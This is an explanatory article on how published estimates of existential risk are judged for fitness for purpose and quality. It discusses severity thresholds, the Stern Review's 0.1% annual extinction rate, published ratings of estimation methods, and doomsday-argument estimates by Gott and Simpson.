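# How estimates of existential risk are evaluated: fitness for purpose and quality of implementation

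## What an existential risk estimate says and what it is for

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. Existential hazards are the events and processes that could lead to one, such as nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a pandemic. Philosophers, physicists, economists and risk analysts have published dozens of estimates of the probability of such outcomes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 of them, covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some are based on the geological record, some on computer models, and many on one person's considered guess. There is a smaller literature on which of these estimates deserve any weight, and for what purposes.

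### The parts of an estimate

A complete estimate specifies an event, a severity threshold (the least amount of harm that counts as the catastrophe), a period, a set of conditions, and a probability. Published estimates often lack one or more of these. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century at no better than fifty-fifty. He gave a clear period but no clear threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether a civilisation that collapsed and rebuilt itself within two hundred years would count as having survived.

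The simplest mistakes come from converting a risk from one period to another. If the annual probability of a catastrophe is p, stays constant, and does not depend on what happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 0.2% a year is therefore about 18% a century, close to the 20% obtained by multiplying by 100. Multiplying is nearly exact for very small probabilities, such as one in ten million a year, which is about one in 100,000 a century. It is much less accurate for larger ones. At 1% a year, it gives 100% a century, when the risk is about 63%. A constant annual probability is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, but much less so for anything that depends on technology.

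The conditions attached to an estimate are easy to leave out, even when the figure means little without them. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), a working paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives an example from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. They put the chance of an eventual 6°C of warming at 3% or more if emissions follow a low-to-medium path, and at around 10% if emissions follow a medium-to-high one.

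An estimate can also alter the risk it describes. If a high figure frightens governments into acting, the risk falls and the figure turns out to have been too high. Beard and colleagues therefore generally read estimates as conditional on "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did when the assessor made the estimate. They suspect that this condition overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, but they add that economic development may make global systems more fragile.

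### Probability without a track record

Statisticians use the word "probability" in two ways. Frequentists mean how often something happens in a series of similar cases. Bayesians mean a degree of belief, which a person starts with (the prior) and revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview, illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone who pulls the lever of a slot machine 1,000 times and wins 200 times can estimate the chance of a win at about 20% under either definition. An aircraft of a new design has no such record, so a strict frequentist cannot estimate its chance of crashing until a few have crashed. A Bayesian can start from the crash rate of existing aircraft and adjust for whatever is unusual about the new one.

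Human extinction, like a new aircraft, has no track record from which to calculate a frequency, so most work on existential risk is Bayesian, although Rowe and Beard note that some people in public health still prefer frequencies. Frequencies are still used as evidence about hazards, such as the number of large volcanic eruptions per million years, but estimating how likely an eruption is to cause human extinction always requires some judgement.

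Evidence about existential catastrophe is sparse, so, as Beard and colleagues point out, the prior matters far more than it does in most scientific work. This weakens the standard Bayesian reply to the complaint that priors are arbitrary, which is that people who start with very different priors will reach similar conclusions once they have seen enough evidence.

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk by waiting for the outcome. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked in 1983 that theories about the end of the world cannot be tested by experiment more than once. Nobody would be left to score the forecast after an extinction, and survival provides little evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose that one analyst gives a 1% chance of extinction this century and another gives 10%. Their probabilities of survival are 0.99 and 0.90, so a century without extinction shifts the odds towards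 the first analyst by a factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. Someone who began the century evenly divided between the two would end it 52% confident in the first. Evaluators therefore have to look at how the author arrived at the figure.

### How the threshold moves the answer

Seth Baum of GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, set out what the severity threshold does to a probability in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), a reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox. A nuclear war is not in itself an existential catastrophe. It becomes one only if the harm reaches the threshold, and that depends a good deal on how well the survivors cope. For any one hazard, then:

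P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given the event)

The total over all hazards is roughly the sum of these products. The two factors call for different research. Conventional risk analysis can often supply the first by studying how such events begin and how often. For the second, the analyst needs a probability distribution for the event's severity and takes the portion at or beyond the threshold. Knowing how often wars start, for example, does not help much in estimating how severe they would be.

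An invented example illustrates the scale of the effect. Suppose there are only three hazards. The second column below gives each hazard's chance of occurring per century. Each later column gives the chance that the event, if it happens, does at least the harm in the column's heading, followed by that chance multiplied by the chance in the second column.

| Hazard | Chance of the event | At least a billion deaths | Collapse without recovery, or worse | Extinction |
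|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 30%, so 3% | 2%, so 0.2% | 0.1%, so 0.01% |
| Severe pandemic | 20% | 5%, so 1% | 0.5%, so 0.1% | 0.01%, so 0.002% |
| Large asteroid impact | 0.02% | 50%, so 0.01% | 10%, so 0.002% | 2%, so 0.0004% |
| Sum | | about 4% | about 0.3% | about 0.012% |

The estimate falls from 1 in 25 to about 1 in 330 and then to about 1 in 8,000, although the analyst's beliefs about wars, pandemics and asteroids have not changed. The mix of hazards also changes. Asteroids make up about one part in 400 of the first total and one part in 31 of the last.

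In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave two probabilities for each hazard, which Rowe and Beard reproduce. The first is for an event that could start a chain leading to permanent collapse or extinction, and the second is for that final outcome. Over a hundred years, they estimated 5% and 0.005% for nuclear war, 5% and 0.0001% for a global pandemic, and 0.01% and 0.00013% for a major asteroid impact. By these estimates, a pandemic is 500 times as likely as an asteroid impact to meet the first threshold, but slightly less likely to meet the second. Someone who quotes the figures without their thresholds could therefore support either ranking.

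The sum over hazards is an approximation. It double-counts futures in which two hazards each cross the threshold, but this matters little as long as the probabilities are small. A more serious problem is that it gives no weight to cases where two catastrophes could each fall short of the threshold but cross it together, such as a war that breaks out during a pandemic. Baum discusses concurrent catastrophes, and catastrophes that unfold at different speeds, as complications. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage, and a failure to take adequate precautions.

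The threshold may also be unclear when the outcome is a permanent collapse rather than extinction, because nobody knows how much destruction would rule out recovery. The analyst then has to combine uncertainty about how severe the event would be with uncertainty about how severe it would have to be to prevent recovery. For example, if a war has a 2% chance of killing at least 90% of people and a 0.1% chance of killing at least 99.9%, and the analyst thinks either level is equally likely to be the point of no return, then the second factor in Baum's product is the average of the two chances, about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the lower death toll would be enough to prevent recovery.

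### Whose catastrophe?

Authors differ on how severe a catastrophe must be to count as existential. Beard and colleagues take a very broad view that includes extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these. They warn that some studies in their review do not specify a severity. In a newsletter about the exchange, Baum described existential catastrophe as "roughly synonymous with global catastrophe". Others reserve the term for extinction.

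Part of this is loose usage, but part is a disagreement that clearer usage would not remove. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, welcomed most of what he had written but raised a concern about the definitions. They observed that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. A writer can use such a term to describe what happens to people, to judge how bad it is, or both.

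Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions of the term and shows how much judgement it can involve. She starts with the extinction of the human species, which she finds both too broad and too narrow as a definition. It is too broad because humanity will die out eventually, if only from the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about premature extinction. Also, *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another intelligent and sentient species, or give way to one, and that need not be a catastrophe. The definition is too narrow because it leaves out a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live very badly, and a war after which a small population survives at subsistence level and never rebuilds. Greaves therefore considers definitions that cover any event about as bad as premature extinction, such as one that destroys a large fraction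 of the value of humanity's future.

The threshold is now an amount of value, and people who disagree about value will set it at different levels. On some views in population ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and on these views the absence of future generations is not obviously a great loss. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think extinction is bad, and some writers think it would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves notes that even people with these views may well regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe large enough to meet the threshold.

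Two analysts could agree about every physical and social effect of a nuclear war and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because only one of them counts a permanently poorer world as such a catastrophe. A purely descriptive threshold, such as the death of every human being, avoids this disagreement but leaves out some of the outcomes that worried people in the first place. Requiring permanence also brings back the problem of verification, since, as Greaves points out, an observer just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain whether it would last.

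### Three purposes

An estimate is fit for purpose if it is of the right kind and accurate enough for its use. Rowe and Beard distinguish three purposes. Prediction is the most demanding because it requires the actual probability, for example to weigh a programme's expected costs and benefits or to set insurance terms. Prioritisation requires less accuracy, because a policy maker may only need to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another. Accuracy matters least for coordination, which means getting different groups to work together. A placeholder figure can let people work on other parts of a problem, or get the attention of an audience that insists on numbers whether or not they are appropriate. Enough people have to accept the figure, but even an extreme upper or lower bound may be sufficient if they agree on it.

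These lighter requirements seem right, but they come with conditions. A ranking by probability settles priorities only when the threats are about equally severe and about equally easy to reduce. If one threat is twice as likely as another but ten times as hard to reduce, the ranking may put the wrong one first. S. J. Beard makes a similar point in the interview with Hear This Idea, saying that whether the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war is 1 in 2,000 or 2 in 2,000 rarely affects a decision, and that what matters is how much people can reduce it. Coordination is more awkward, since people may rally to a number partly because they take it for a prediction. Rowe and Beard read the engineer Martin Hellman's 2011 figure for nuclear war as a low estimate that he used because people would find it easy to agree on. Readers who know this will presumably treat the figure differently.

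In the working paper, Rowe and Beard also distinguish between using a probability "in context" and "out of context". People use it in context when it directly helps them allocate resources to reducing the risk. They use it out of context when it serves another purpose, such as setting a discount rate, raising awareness, justifying further research or identifying an uncertainty worth reducing. Both uses are legitimate, but it is risky to move a figure from one to the other without checking that it is good enough for the new use. Rowe and Beard think that figures made for use out of context are especially easy to misapply.

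The form of a statement should also depend on its use. A quantified statement gives a single number, such as a one in ten million annual chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Cost-benefit analysis needs such numbers, though Rowe and Beard think they are often unrealistic for existential risks and tend to produce overconfidence. A semi-quantified statement gives a range, or a word with an agreed numerical meaning. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities between 0 and 10%. A qualitative statement contains no probabilities. It may map the causes of a catastrophe or rank catastrophes by their worst outcome, though such a ranking ignores likelihood and cannot distinguish between two hazards that could both cause extinction.

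Ranges represent uncertainty more honestly than single numbers, but readers handle them worse. Rowe and Beard complain that policy makers and journalists reduce a range to a point by taking the middle or one of the ends. They cite an estimate by Anthony Barrett and colleagues that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies, with 90% confidence, between 0.001% and 7%. The ordinary midpoint of that range is 3.5%, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.08%. The logarithmic midpoint is arguably the more natural choice when the ends differ by a factor of 7,000. If the annual probability stayed constant, the probability over a century would be between 0.1% and 99.9%. Rowe and Beard argue that such a high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention. This seems a better reading than dismissing the estimate as too vague, at least until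 someone lowers the upper end.

Rowe and Beard argue that a mistaken or overconfident probability can lead to a worse result than no assessment, particularly when it merely reflects biases that people already hold. They are responding to the argument that any number is better than none because people can improve it later, and they concede that a number adds usable information.

### The Stern Review's extinction rate

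One of the most widely cited probabilities of human extinction, 0.1% a year, comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which the British Treasury published in 2006. Stern needed it to set a discount rate, the rate at which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. He rejected the idea that welfare matters less merely because it comes later. His only reason for discounting future welfare itself was that future people might never exist, because an asteroid or a devastating war had ended the human race first. So he set the "pure" part of the discount rate equal to an annual chance of extinction. The full rate has a second part for economic growth, since an extra pound is worth less to richer people. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, and a doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra pound, the full rate is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6% a year.

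Small differences in the extinction part of the discount rate have large effects over a century. At 0.1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 90% of welfare today, and at 1% it counts for about 37%. A critic who wanted the 1% rate and, like Stern, justified it only by the risk of extinction would have to accept a 63% chance of extinction within a hundred years, compared with 9.5% at Stern's rate of 0.1%.

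Rowe and Beard say that Stern chose 0.1% to give the highest pure discount rate he thought might be justified, apparently influenced by statements by Rees. Most of his audience wanted a higher rate, and he picked a figure they would not dismiss as too low. Erring high was sensible for his purpose. A higher extinction rate raises the discount rate, which weakens the case for cutting emissions, so a case that holds at 0.1% also holds at any lower rate. But 0.1% was the top of the range he thought defensible rather than his best guess, so it is too high as an estimate of how likely extinction is.

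People still cite Stern's figure as a prediction. Rowe and Beard's catalogue lists it under climate change, as a 10% probability of human extinction by the end of the century. They add a note that the figure does not relate to climate change and that Stern made it for coordination rather than prediction. Without the note, readers could not tell that this forecast for the century came from a constant rate meant to apply in any year.

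Longer periods make the problem worse. A fixed risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, and a discount rate is weak support for such a strong conclusion. If the true rate is instead equally likely to be 0.2% forever or zero forever, the average is still 0.1% and the risk over a century barely changes, from 9.5% to 9.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about one half. Treating the rate as known therefore makes little difference to an analysis that covers a century, but it determines the result of a judgement about humanity's long-run prospects.

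### Suitability and execution

Whether a method suits its use is a separate question from how well it was carried out. A careful count of craters can give a sound frequency for asteroid impacts, but it doesn't help estimate the risk from artificial intelligence, which has left no comparable record. A survey of experts is at least a possible method for artificial intelligence, but surveying whoever happened to attend one conference is a poor way to carry it out. Stern's figure suited its use in a discount rate fairly well, although he reached it by judgement alone.

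Beard and colleagues scored the available methods against four criteria and found that none was clearly best. They concluded that a method's suitability to the researcher's needs and circumstances matters more than its overall performance. Their sharper criticism is that researchers keep citing figures from badly executed studies when more robust estimates of the same risk exist. More data and clearer assumptions can fix a carelessly made estimate, but they can't make even a sound estimate suitable for a purpose that requires estimating something else.

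## Criteria for judging the methods

To compare methods, an evaluator needs a list of the qualities a good method should have. Evaluators have published at least three such lists since 2013, and some of the same people worked on two of them.

### Nine criteria and no ranking

In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that researchers and commissions were warning of a high risk of human extinction without estimates from a rigorous method suited to such a risk. Tonn and Stiefel compared seven methods that might do better.

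Four of the seven methods were already established. In simple elicitation, a person thinks about the evidence and states a probability. In the "whole evidence Bayesian" method, the assessor divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats and combines their probabilities using Bayes' rule. In evidential reasoning, the assessor states how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and how strongly it supports extinction, and the two figures can add up to less than 100%. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables that influence it.

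The other three methods were new. An assessor could draw a simple causal model of extinction and search existing knowledge for anything that would affect its parts. The assessor could instead imagine a range of extinction scenarios before giving a probability, or have a computer add up the risk along many possible paths to extinction.

Tonn and Stiefel used nine criteria. Two are the effort needed to set up a method and the effort needed from the people who supply the probabilities. Two more are whether the method can model the extinction event itself and whether it can incorporate scientific estimates of the events that contribute to it. Another is the transparency of the inputs and outputs. The next three are acceptability to academics, credibility and usefulness to policy makers, and how easily non-experts can follow the process and its results. The last is accuracy in other contexts.

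Only the ninth criterion concerns a method's track record, which has to come from forecasts of something other than extinction. A method that is familiar and easy to explain could do well on all three reception criteria and still be inaccurate.

According to Rowe and Beard, Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method, gave no overall ranking, and recommended combining the methods. Analysts would give all the results to a panel of experts, who would then make holistic assessments, meaning overall probabilities reached by reflection rather than calculation.

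### The 2018 ratings

In their 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard rated eight methods on four criteria. Rigour meant how far a method avoids arbitrary figures and uses scientific techniques to get accurate ones. Handling of uncertainty meant whether a method can produce useful results when uncertainty is high, and whether it can identify and quantify that uncertainty. Simplicity covered how complex a method is and how much time and resources it needs. The last criterion was how easily people can communicate the results and use them in decisions.

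Roger Cooke's "classical approach" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In the Delphi method, experts revise their estimates over several rounds after reading one another's anonymous reasons. A prediction market lets people trade on whether an event will happen. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year.

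| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Simplicity | Ease of communicating and using results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from existing data | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Modelling | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Individual subjective opinion | Low | High | High | High |
| Unstructured aggregation of opinions | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Classical approach | High | High | Medium | Medium |
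| Delphi method | High | High | Low | High |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Superforecasting | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A single expert's opinion and a full Delphi study both get three Highs and a Low. Rowe and Beard nonetheless wrote that, for most purposes, people should prefer a Delphi estimate to one expert's view. The matching ratings probably come from how the second criterion is defined. If a method gets credit for producing a result when uncertainty is high, individual opinion will always do well, because an expert can always give a number.

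### Which estimates the review covers

Rowe and Beard also compiled a catalogue of published estimates. They started from a list of resources on existential risk by Bruce Schneier, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's report for the Global Challenges Foundation, and an early version of a semi-automated database of relevant publications. They then followed up citations and asked colleagues in Cambridge and elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to find the figures that people in the field were using, but it is less likely to find an estimate in an insurance or engineering report that none of those people had read.

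The 2020 article by Beard and colleagues gives slightly inconsistent figures for the size of its review, with 67 claims in the summary and 66 sources in the text. Neither figure is a count of separate publications. The notes give five source numbers to one 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, apparently because it covered several hazards.

This affects how to read one of the review's main findings, that 45% of the sources (about 30 of the 66) relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. One survey makes up roughly a sixth of this group, which also includes every source on artificial intelligence.

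Beard and colleagues left out some work that did not make a quantified claim of its own. They excluded a model of nuclear war by Baum and two co-authors because it did not give an overall probability, and an extinction estimate by Tonn and Stiefel because it seemed to be only an illustration. These rules are sensible for a review of quantified claims, but they leave out analysts who model a hazard carefully and decline to put a number on it. The 45% therefore describes only people who were willing to state a number.

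### Four criteria and ten methods

For the 2020 article, the authors redefined the four criteria and listed three considerations under each:

- Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. It depends on whether the method can draw on a broad range of information and expertise, whether it has a suitable way of turning this into a judgement, and how easily users can add new information or combine judgements.
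- Uncertainty is how well a method copes with gaps in knowledge. It depends on whether users can quantify their confidence, whether the method tends to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty, and whether it helps people identify and overcome bias.
- Accessibility is whether small, interdisciplinary research groups can use the method. It depends on the time required, the expertise that a lead researcher needs, and any other barriers.
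- Utility is whether the results help with policy and priorities and are easy to communicate. It depends on their credibility with scientists and others, whether they include useful numbers, and whether they offer further insight into the risk and how to manage it.

Tonn and Stiefel's ninth criterion, accuracy in other contexts, is not among these twelve considerations. Beard and colleagues discuss track records when they explain their ratings, but a good record does not count directly towards any score.

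They also divided the methods differently. "Analytical approaches" are arguments that do not use specific evidence about hazards, such as the doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our place in human history. Toy models are very simple models, and fault trees are diagrams that work back from a failure to its causes. "Weighted aggregation" includes Cooke's method and superforecasting. "Enhanced solicitation" means improving experts' answers through training, better questioning or a procedure such as Delphi.

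The ratings below come from *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, in which an asterisk seems to mark a less confident rating. The last column, which is not in the original table, is the sum of the scores for rigour, uncertainty and utility, with Very Low, Low, Medium and High coded as 1 to 4 and split ratings counted at their midpoint.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Used for | Quality total |
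|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low | Existential risk in general | 3 |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids | 6 |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI | 8 |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* | None | 10.5 |
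| Adapting large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids | 12 |
| Individual subjective opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war | 5.5 |
| Aggregated opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general | 7 |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low | None | 6.5 |
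| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general | 9.5 |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | Existential risk in general | 7 |

Every method scores Low or Very Low on at least one criterion. Beard and colleagues say that Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and enhanced solicitation score highest. Among the more accessible methods, they think toy models and opinion surveys perform best. This ranking does not quite match their table, in which fault trees score the same as surveys on three criteria and higher on utility.

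Some ratings describe a method's potential, and others describe how people have actually used it. Nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly, so its scores rest on its performance in fields such as industrial safety and flood modelling. Large-scale models get their Highs for well-executed applications. Individual opinion gets a Very Low for uncertainty, in particular because it does little to overcome bias. But Beard and colleagues think a few hours of training would allow most people to judge reliably how uncertain they are. If they had also rated individual opinion at its best, the gap between it and the other methods would presumably be smaller.

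The ratings for weighted aggregation are the hardest to accept. The paper cites several studies in which Cooke's method outperformed simple averaging, but it rates weighted aggregation no higher than simple surveys on any criterion, and lower on rigour and accessibility. The reason given is that no test can show who is good at predicting unprecedented events, and nobody knows how success with short-term forecasts relates to success with long-term ones. This is a good reason to doubt the weights, but a weaker reason to prefer equal weights, which have no record on existential catastrophes either. Uninformative weights would do some harm by making the result depend on fewer experts, but the weights would have to be nearly useless for this harm to exceed their benefit.

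### One panel or many methods

Beard and colleagues reject Tonn and Stiefel's proposal to give all the results to one panel. They think it would merge different perspectives into one, lose some of the insights each offers and introduce bias. It would also make the work harder, which might discourage researchers from doing empirical studies at all. They would rather researchers use whichever methods best suit their circumstances.

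Rowe and Beard had already objected that a panel might apply results from one context to another where they do not hold. A count of past events, for example, may be worse than useless for a hazard that people create. A Delphi study looks promising when the aim is to get different groups to agree on a figure. Even a simple fault tree may give more insight into how a risk arises, although critics will find it easier to dismiss.

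The two papers define the context differently. The 2018 paper recommends methods that have already proved effective for the hazard in question. The 2020 paper says that most methods could be applied far more widely, and that the choice should depend more on a team's resources, whether the research is for science or policy, and how people will use the findings.

Beard and colleagues say that the four criteria need not be equally important, so the best method under the 2020 scores depends on the user's circumstances. A government with plenty of money and time might ignore accessibility and choose adapted large-scale models, which score the maximum of 12 on the other three criteria. A small team might give accessibility as much weight as the other three combined. Toy models would then come top, with 18 points out of 24, while large-scale models would score 15, the same as the analytical approaches.

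Still, dropping the panel does not remove the need to combine results. If a fault tree and a survey give very different probabilities for the same hazard, a policy maker who receives both has to reconcile them, probably without recording how. A panel would do this openly, and analysts could publish the separate results next to the panel's figure, which would address much of the worry about lost insights. The proposal is also fairly close to the Delphi technique, which Beard and colleagues want researchers to use more, since both ask experts to reconsider their views in light of other evidence. The objection about context is stronger, because a panel that treats a figure meant for persuasion as a prediction will give the mistake more authority.

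In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) also call for more variety in the field's definitions and frameworks, as well as its tools. Their suggestions include deliberative democratic processes. These raise the question of who is entitled to take part, which is not among the nine criteria or the twelve considerations. Beard and colleagues value a range of perspectives because it brings in more information. The usual case for a democratic process is that people should have a say in risks that affect them, even if their views do not make the estimate more accurate.

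### Ease against quality

In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary of his reply, Baum reports that the methods with good 2020 ratings for rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to have bad ones for accessibility. He warns that quick, simple calculations are tempting and that their flaws are easy to overlook.

The quality totals in the table support his view. Their correlation with accessibility, coded in the same way, is about −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The coding assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, which may not be true, and there are only ten methods. The rank correlation is almost the same, at −0.85. Without the two extremes (the analytical approaches and the large-scale models), the correlation weakens to −0.74. Weighted aggregation is the exception, since it is hard to use and has a total of only 6.5. Without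 it, the correlation is −0.94.

This pattern is partly to be expected in any list of methods that people take seriously, because few researchers would use a method that was both difficult and poor, and most would already have adopted one that was both easy and good. So the pattern does not show that improving an estimate made with a particular method requires great effort.

In their reply, Beard and colleagues accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. These claims are compatible because a trade-off only constrains people who are already getting as much quality as they can for their effort, and most people who produced existential risk estimates were not. The 2020 article gives several examples of easy improvements. Authors could explain their reasoning and say how uncertain they are, which would take little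 extra work and might even make it easier to reach a judgement. In one study of forecasting, an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved accuracy.

Few people make these improvements, even though they take little time or money. Beard and colleagues think the main reasons are reputational. An author who admits uncertainty may seem less credible, and one who explains the reasoning gives critics something to attack. These risks could count among the "other barriers" under accessibility, but individual opinion is still rated High on that criterion, so the raters do not seem to have given them much weight.

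### How far the ratings moved

The 2018 and 2020 tables provide a rough test of how stable such ratings are, because two of the three people who wrote the 2020 article also wrote the 2018 paper. Extrapolation's rating for rigour fell from High to Low. Individual opinion's rating for uncertainty fell from High, the top of the scale, to Very Low, the bottom.

These changes were part of a wider pattern. Seven of the eight methods in the 2018 table have a reasonably close match in the 2020 one, if both Cooke's method and superforecasting count as weighted aggregation. (The eighth, modelling, became several rows.) This gives 21 pairs of ratings for rigour, uncertainty and utility, using ease of communication in place of utility for 2018. Sixteen of the 21 fell, four stayed the same, and one rose by half a step. Ratings for ease of use changed much less, with five of the seven staying the same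 and the other two falling by one step. This may be because people find it easier to judge how much work a method takes than how good its answers are.

Part of the fall came from changes to the framework. The 2018 table uses only three levels, while the later scale also has Very Low. "Uncertainty" no longer gave credit for producing a result in difficult conditions, which would account for much of the fall for individual opinion. "Utility" came to include credibility with scientists, and extrapolation now shared a row with toy models. The authors' opinion of extrapolation changed less than its rating for rigour did. Both papers conclude that it has limited appeal for estimating existential risk, though a reader who saw only the tables would think the authors had changed their minds completely.

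Baum's pattern is also much weaker in the earlier table, where the same calculation gives a correlation of about −0.44. One reason is that the ease of communication criterion tends to favour simple methods; without it, the correlation is −0.56. The trade-off is plausible on general grounds, but the evidence for a strong trade-off comes from one set of ratings.

The criteria may not be as separate as they look. In the 2020 table, the scores for rigour and utility have a correlation of 0.89. Rigorous methods may be more useful, or the raters' overall impression of each method may have influenced all of its scores, which is a common problem when the same people rate something on several scales.

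Beard and colleagues call their framework informal, so it would be unfair to expect it to be as reliable as a laboratory measurement. They mention that some evaluators were slightly more favourable to weighted aggregation, but the table gives only one combined rating for each criterion. In a better test, a larger group who had no part in writing the article would rate the methods independently using the same definitions, and the spread of their ratings would be published. Until then, a one-step difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better, though the difference between a total of 3 and a total of 12 deserves more weight.

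### Rating a method and rating a study

Even a reliable rating for a method would not show whether a particular study was any good. Beard and colleagues say that most surveys in their review took little care over the range of participants, the statistical analysis or the measurement of uncertainty. They make an exception for a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, but the table covers it in the same row as the weaker surveys. The High ratings for large-scale models likewise do not apply to the work of someone who adjusts a climate model's output without understanding how the model works, and Beard and colleagues are openly sceptical of such attempts.

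Some studies fit more than one row. Martin Hellman's 2008 calculation of the risk of nuclear war is partly extrapolation and partly individual opinion. It multiplies a historical frequency, three potentially dangerous events in 50 years, by further probabilities, some of which come from the personal estimates of people involved in the Cuban missile crisis. A reader could classify it either way, and which classification gave it the better rating would depend on the criterion.

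The twelve considerations are more useful as questions about an individual study, because two studies that use the same method can differ greatly on them. For a survey, a reader can check who was invited to take part, whether they answered independently, and whether the authors reported the spread of answers as well as the median. For a model, the reader can check which inputs came from data and which from guesswork, and how much the result changes when the guesses do.

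## Estimates from humanity's survival so far

Some estimates of extinction risk use only the length of human history, or the number of people born so far, and an assumption about what we can learn from it. They need neither a survey nor a model of any hazard. The results range from about a one in five chance of extinction this century to less than one in 8,000, although the lower figure covers only natural causes.

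### Gott's 5,100 years

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published one of the best-known versions of the doomsday argument in 1993. It assumes only that we are observing humanity at a randomly selected moment in its existence (*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, 2014).

Let f be the fraction of humanity's total lifespan that has already passed. If the present is a random moment in that lifespan, f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so there is a 97.5% chance that it is below 0.975. When f is 0.975, the remaining 0.025 is 1/39 as long as the past. We can therefore be 97.5% confident that humanity's future will be at least 1/39 as long as its past. Humanity has existed for 200,000 years, so it would last at least about 5,100 more (200,000 ÷ 39).

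The same reasoning at the other end gives a 97.5% chance that humanity will last at most another 7.8 million years, or 39 times its age so far. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists Gott's figure as a 5% chance of falling outside this range. Only half of that 5% is a risk of early extinction, and the rest is the chance of an exceptionally long future.

More generally, the chance that humanity ends within the next x years is x ÷ (200,000 + x). This gives even odds of lasting another 200,000 years, and a risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, for the next century.

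### Counting births

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, applied similar reasoning to people instead of years and got a much higher risk. He assumed that about 100 billion people had been born so far. The chance that humanity ends before another B births is then B ÷ (B + 100 billion), which has the same form as Gott's formula. At the current 140 million births a year, about 12 billion people would be born between 2016 and 2100, which gives a risk of about 10.5%. Simpson allowed the number of past births to be up to three times higher or lower, and reported 13%.

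Beard and colleagues attribute a different figure to Simpson, a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. They probably multiplied the 0.2% annual risk in his summary by 100. Aird compounds the same rate to get 18%. A constant rate only approximates Simpson's forecast, in which the annual risk falls as more people are born. Over a full century, his formula gives about 12% with his central figures and about 14% with his allowance for uncertainty.

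Even 12% is nearly 250 times Gott's 0.05%, because births have not been spread evenly over time. One hundred billion births in 200,000 years is an average of 500,000 a year, and the current rate is 280 times that. Another century therefore adds a much larger proportion to the number of people who have ever lived than to the length of human history.

If we think of ourselves as typical humans, counting births seems more consistent, because a randomly chosen person is much more likely to live in a crowded century than in an empty one. However, the formula then limits the number of future people, not future years. At current birth rates, Simpson's forecast gives humanity even odds of lasting about another 700 years. If births fell to a tenth of the current rate, the figure would be about 7,000 years.

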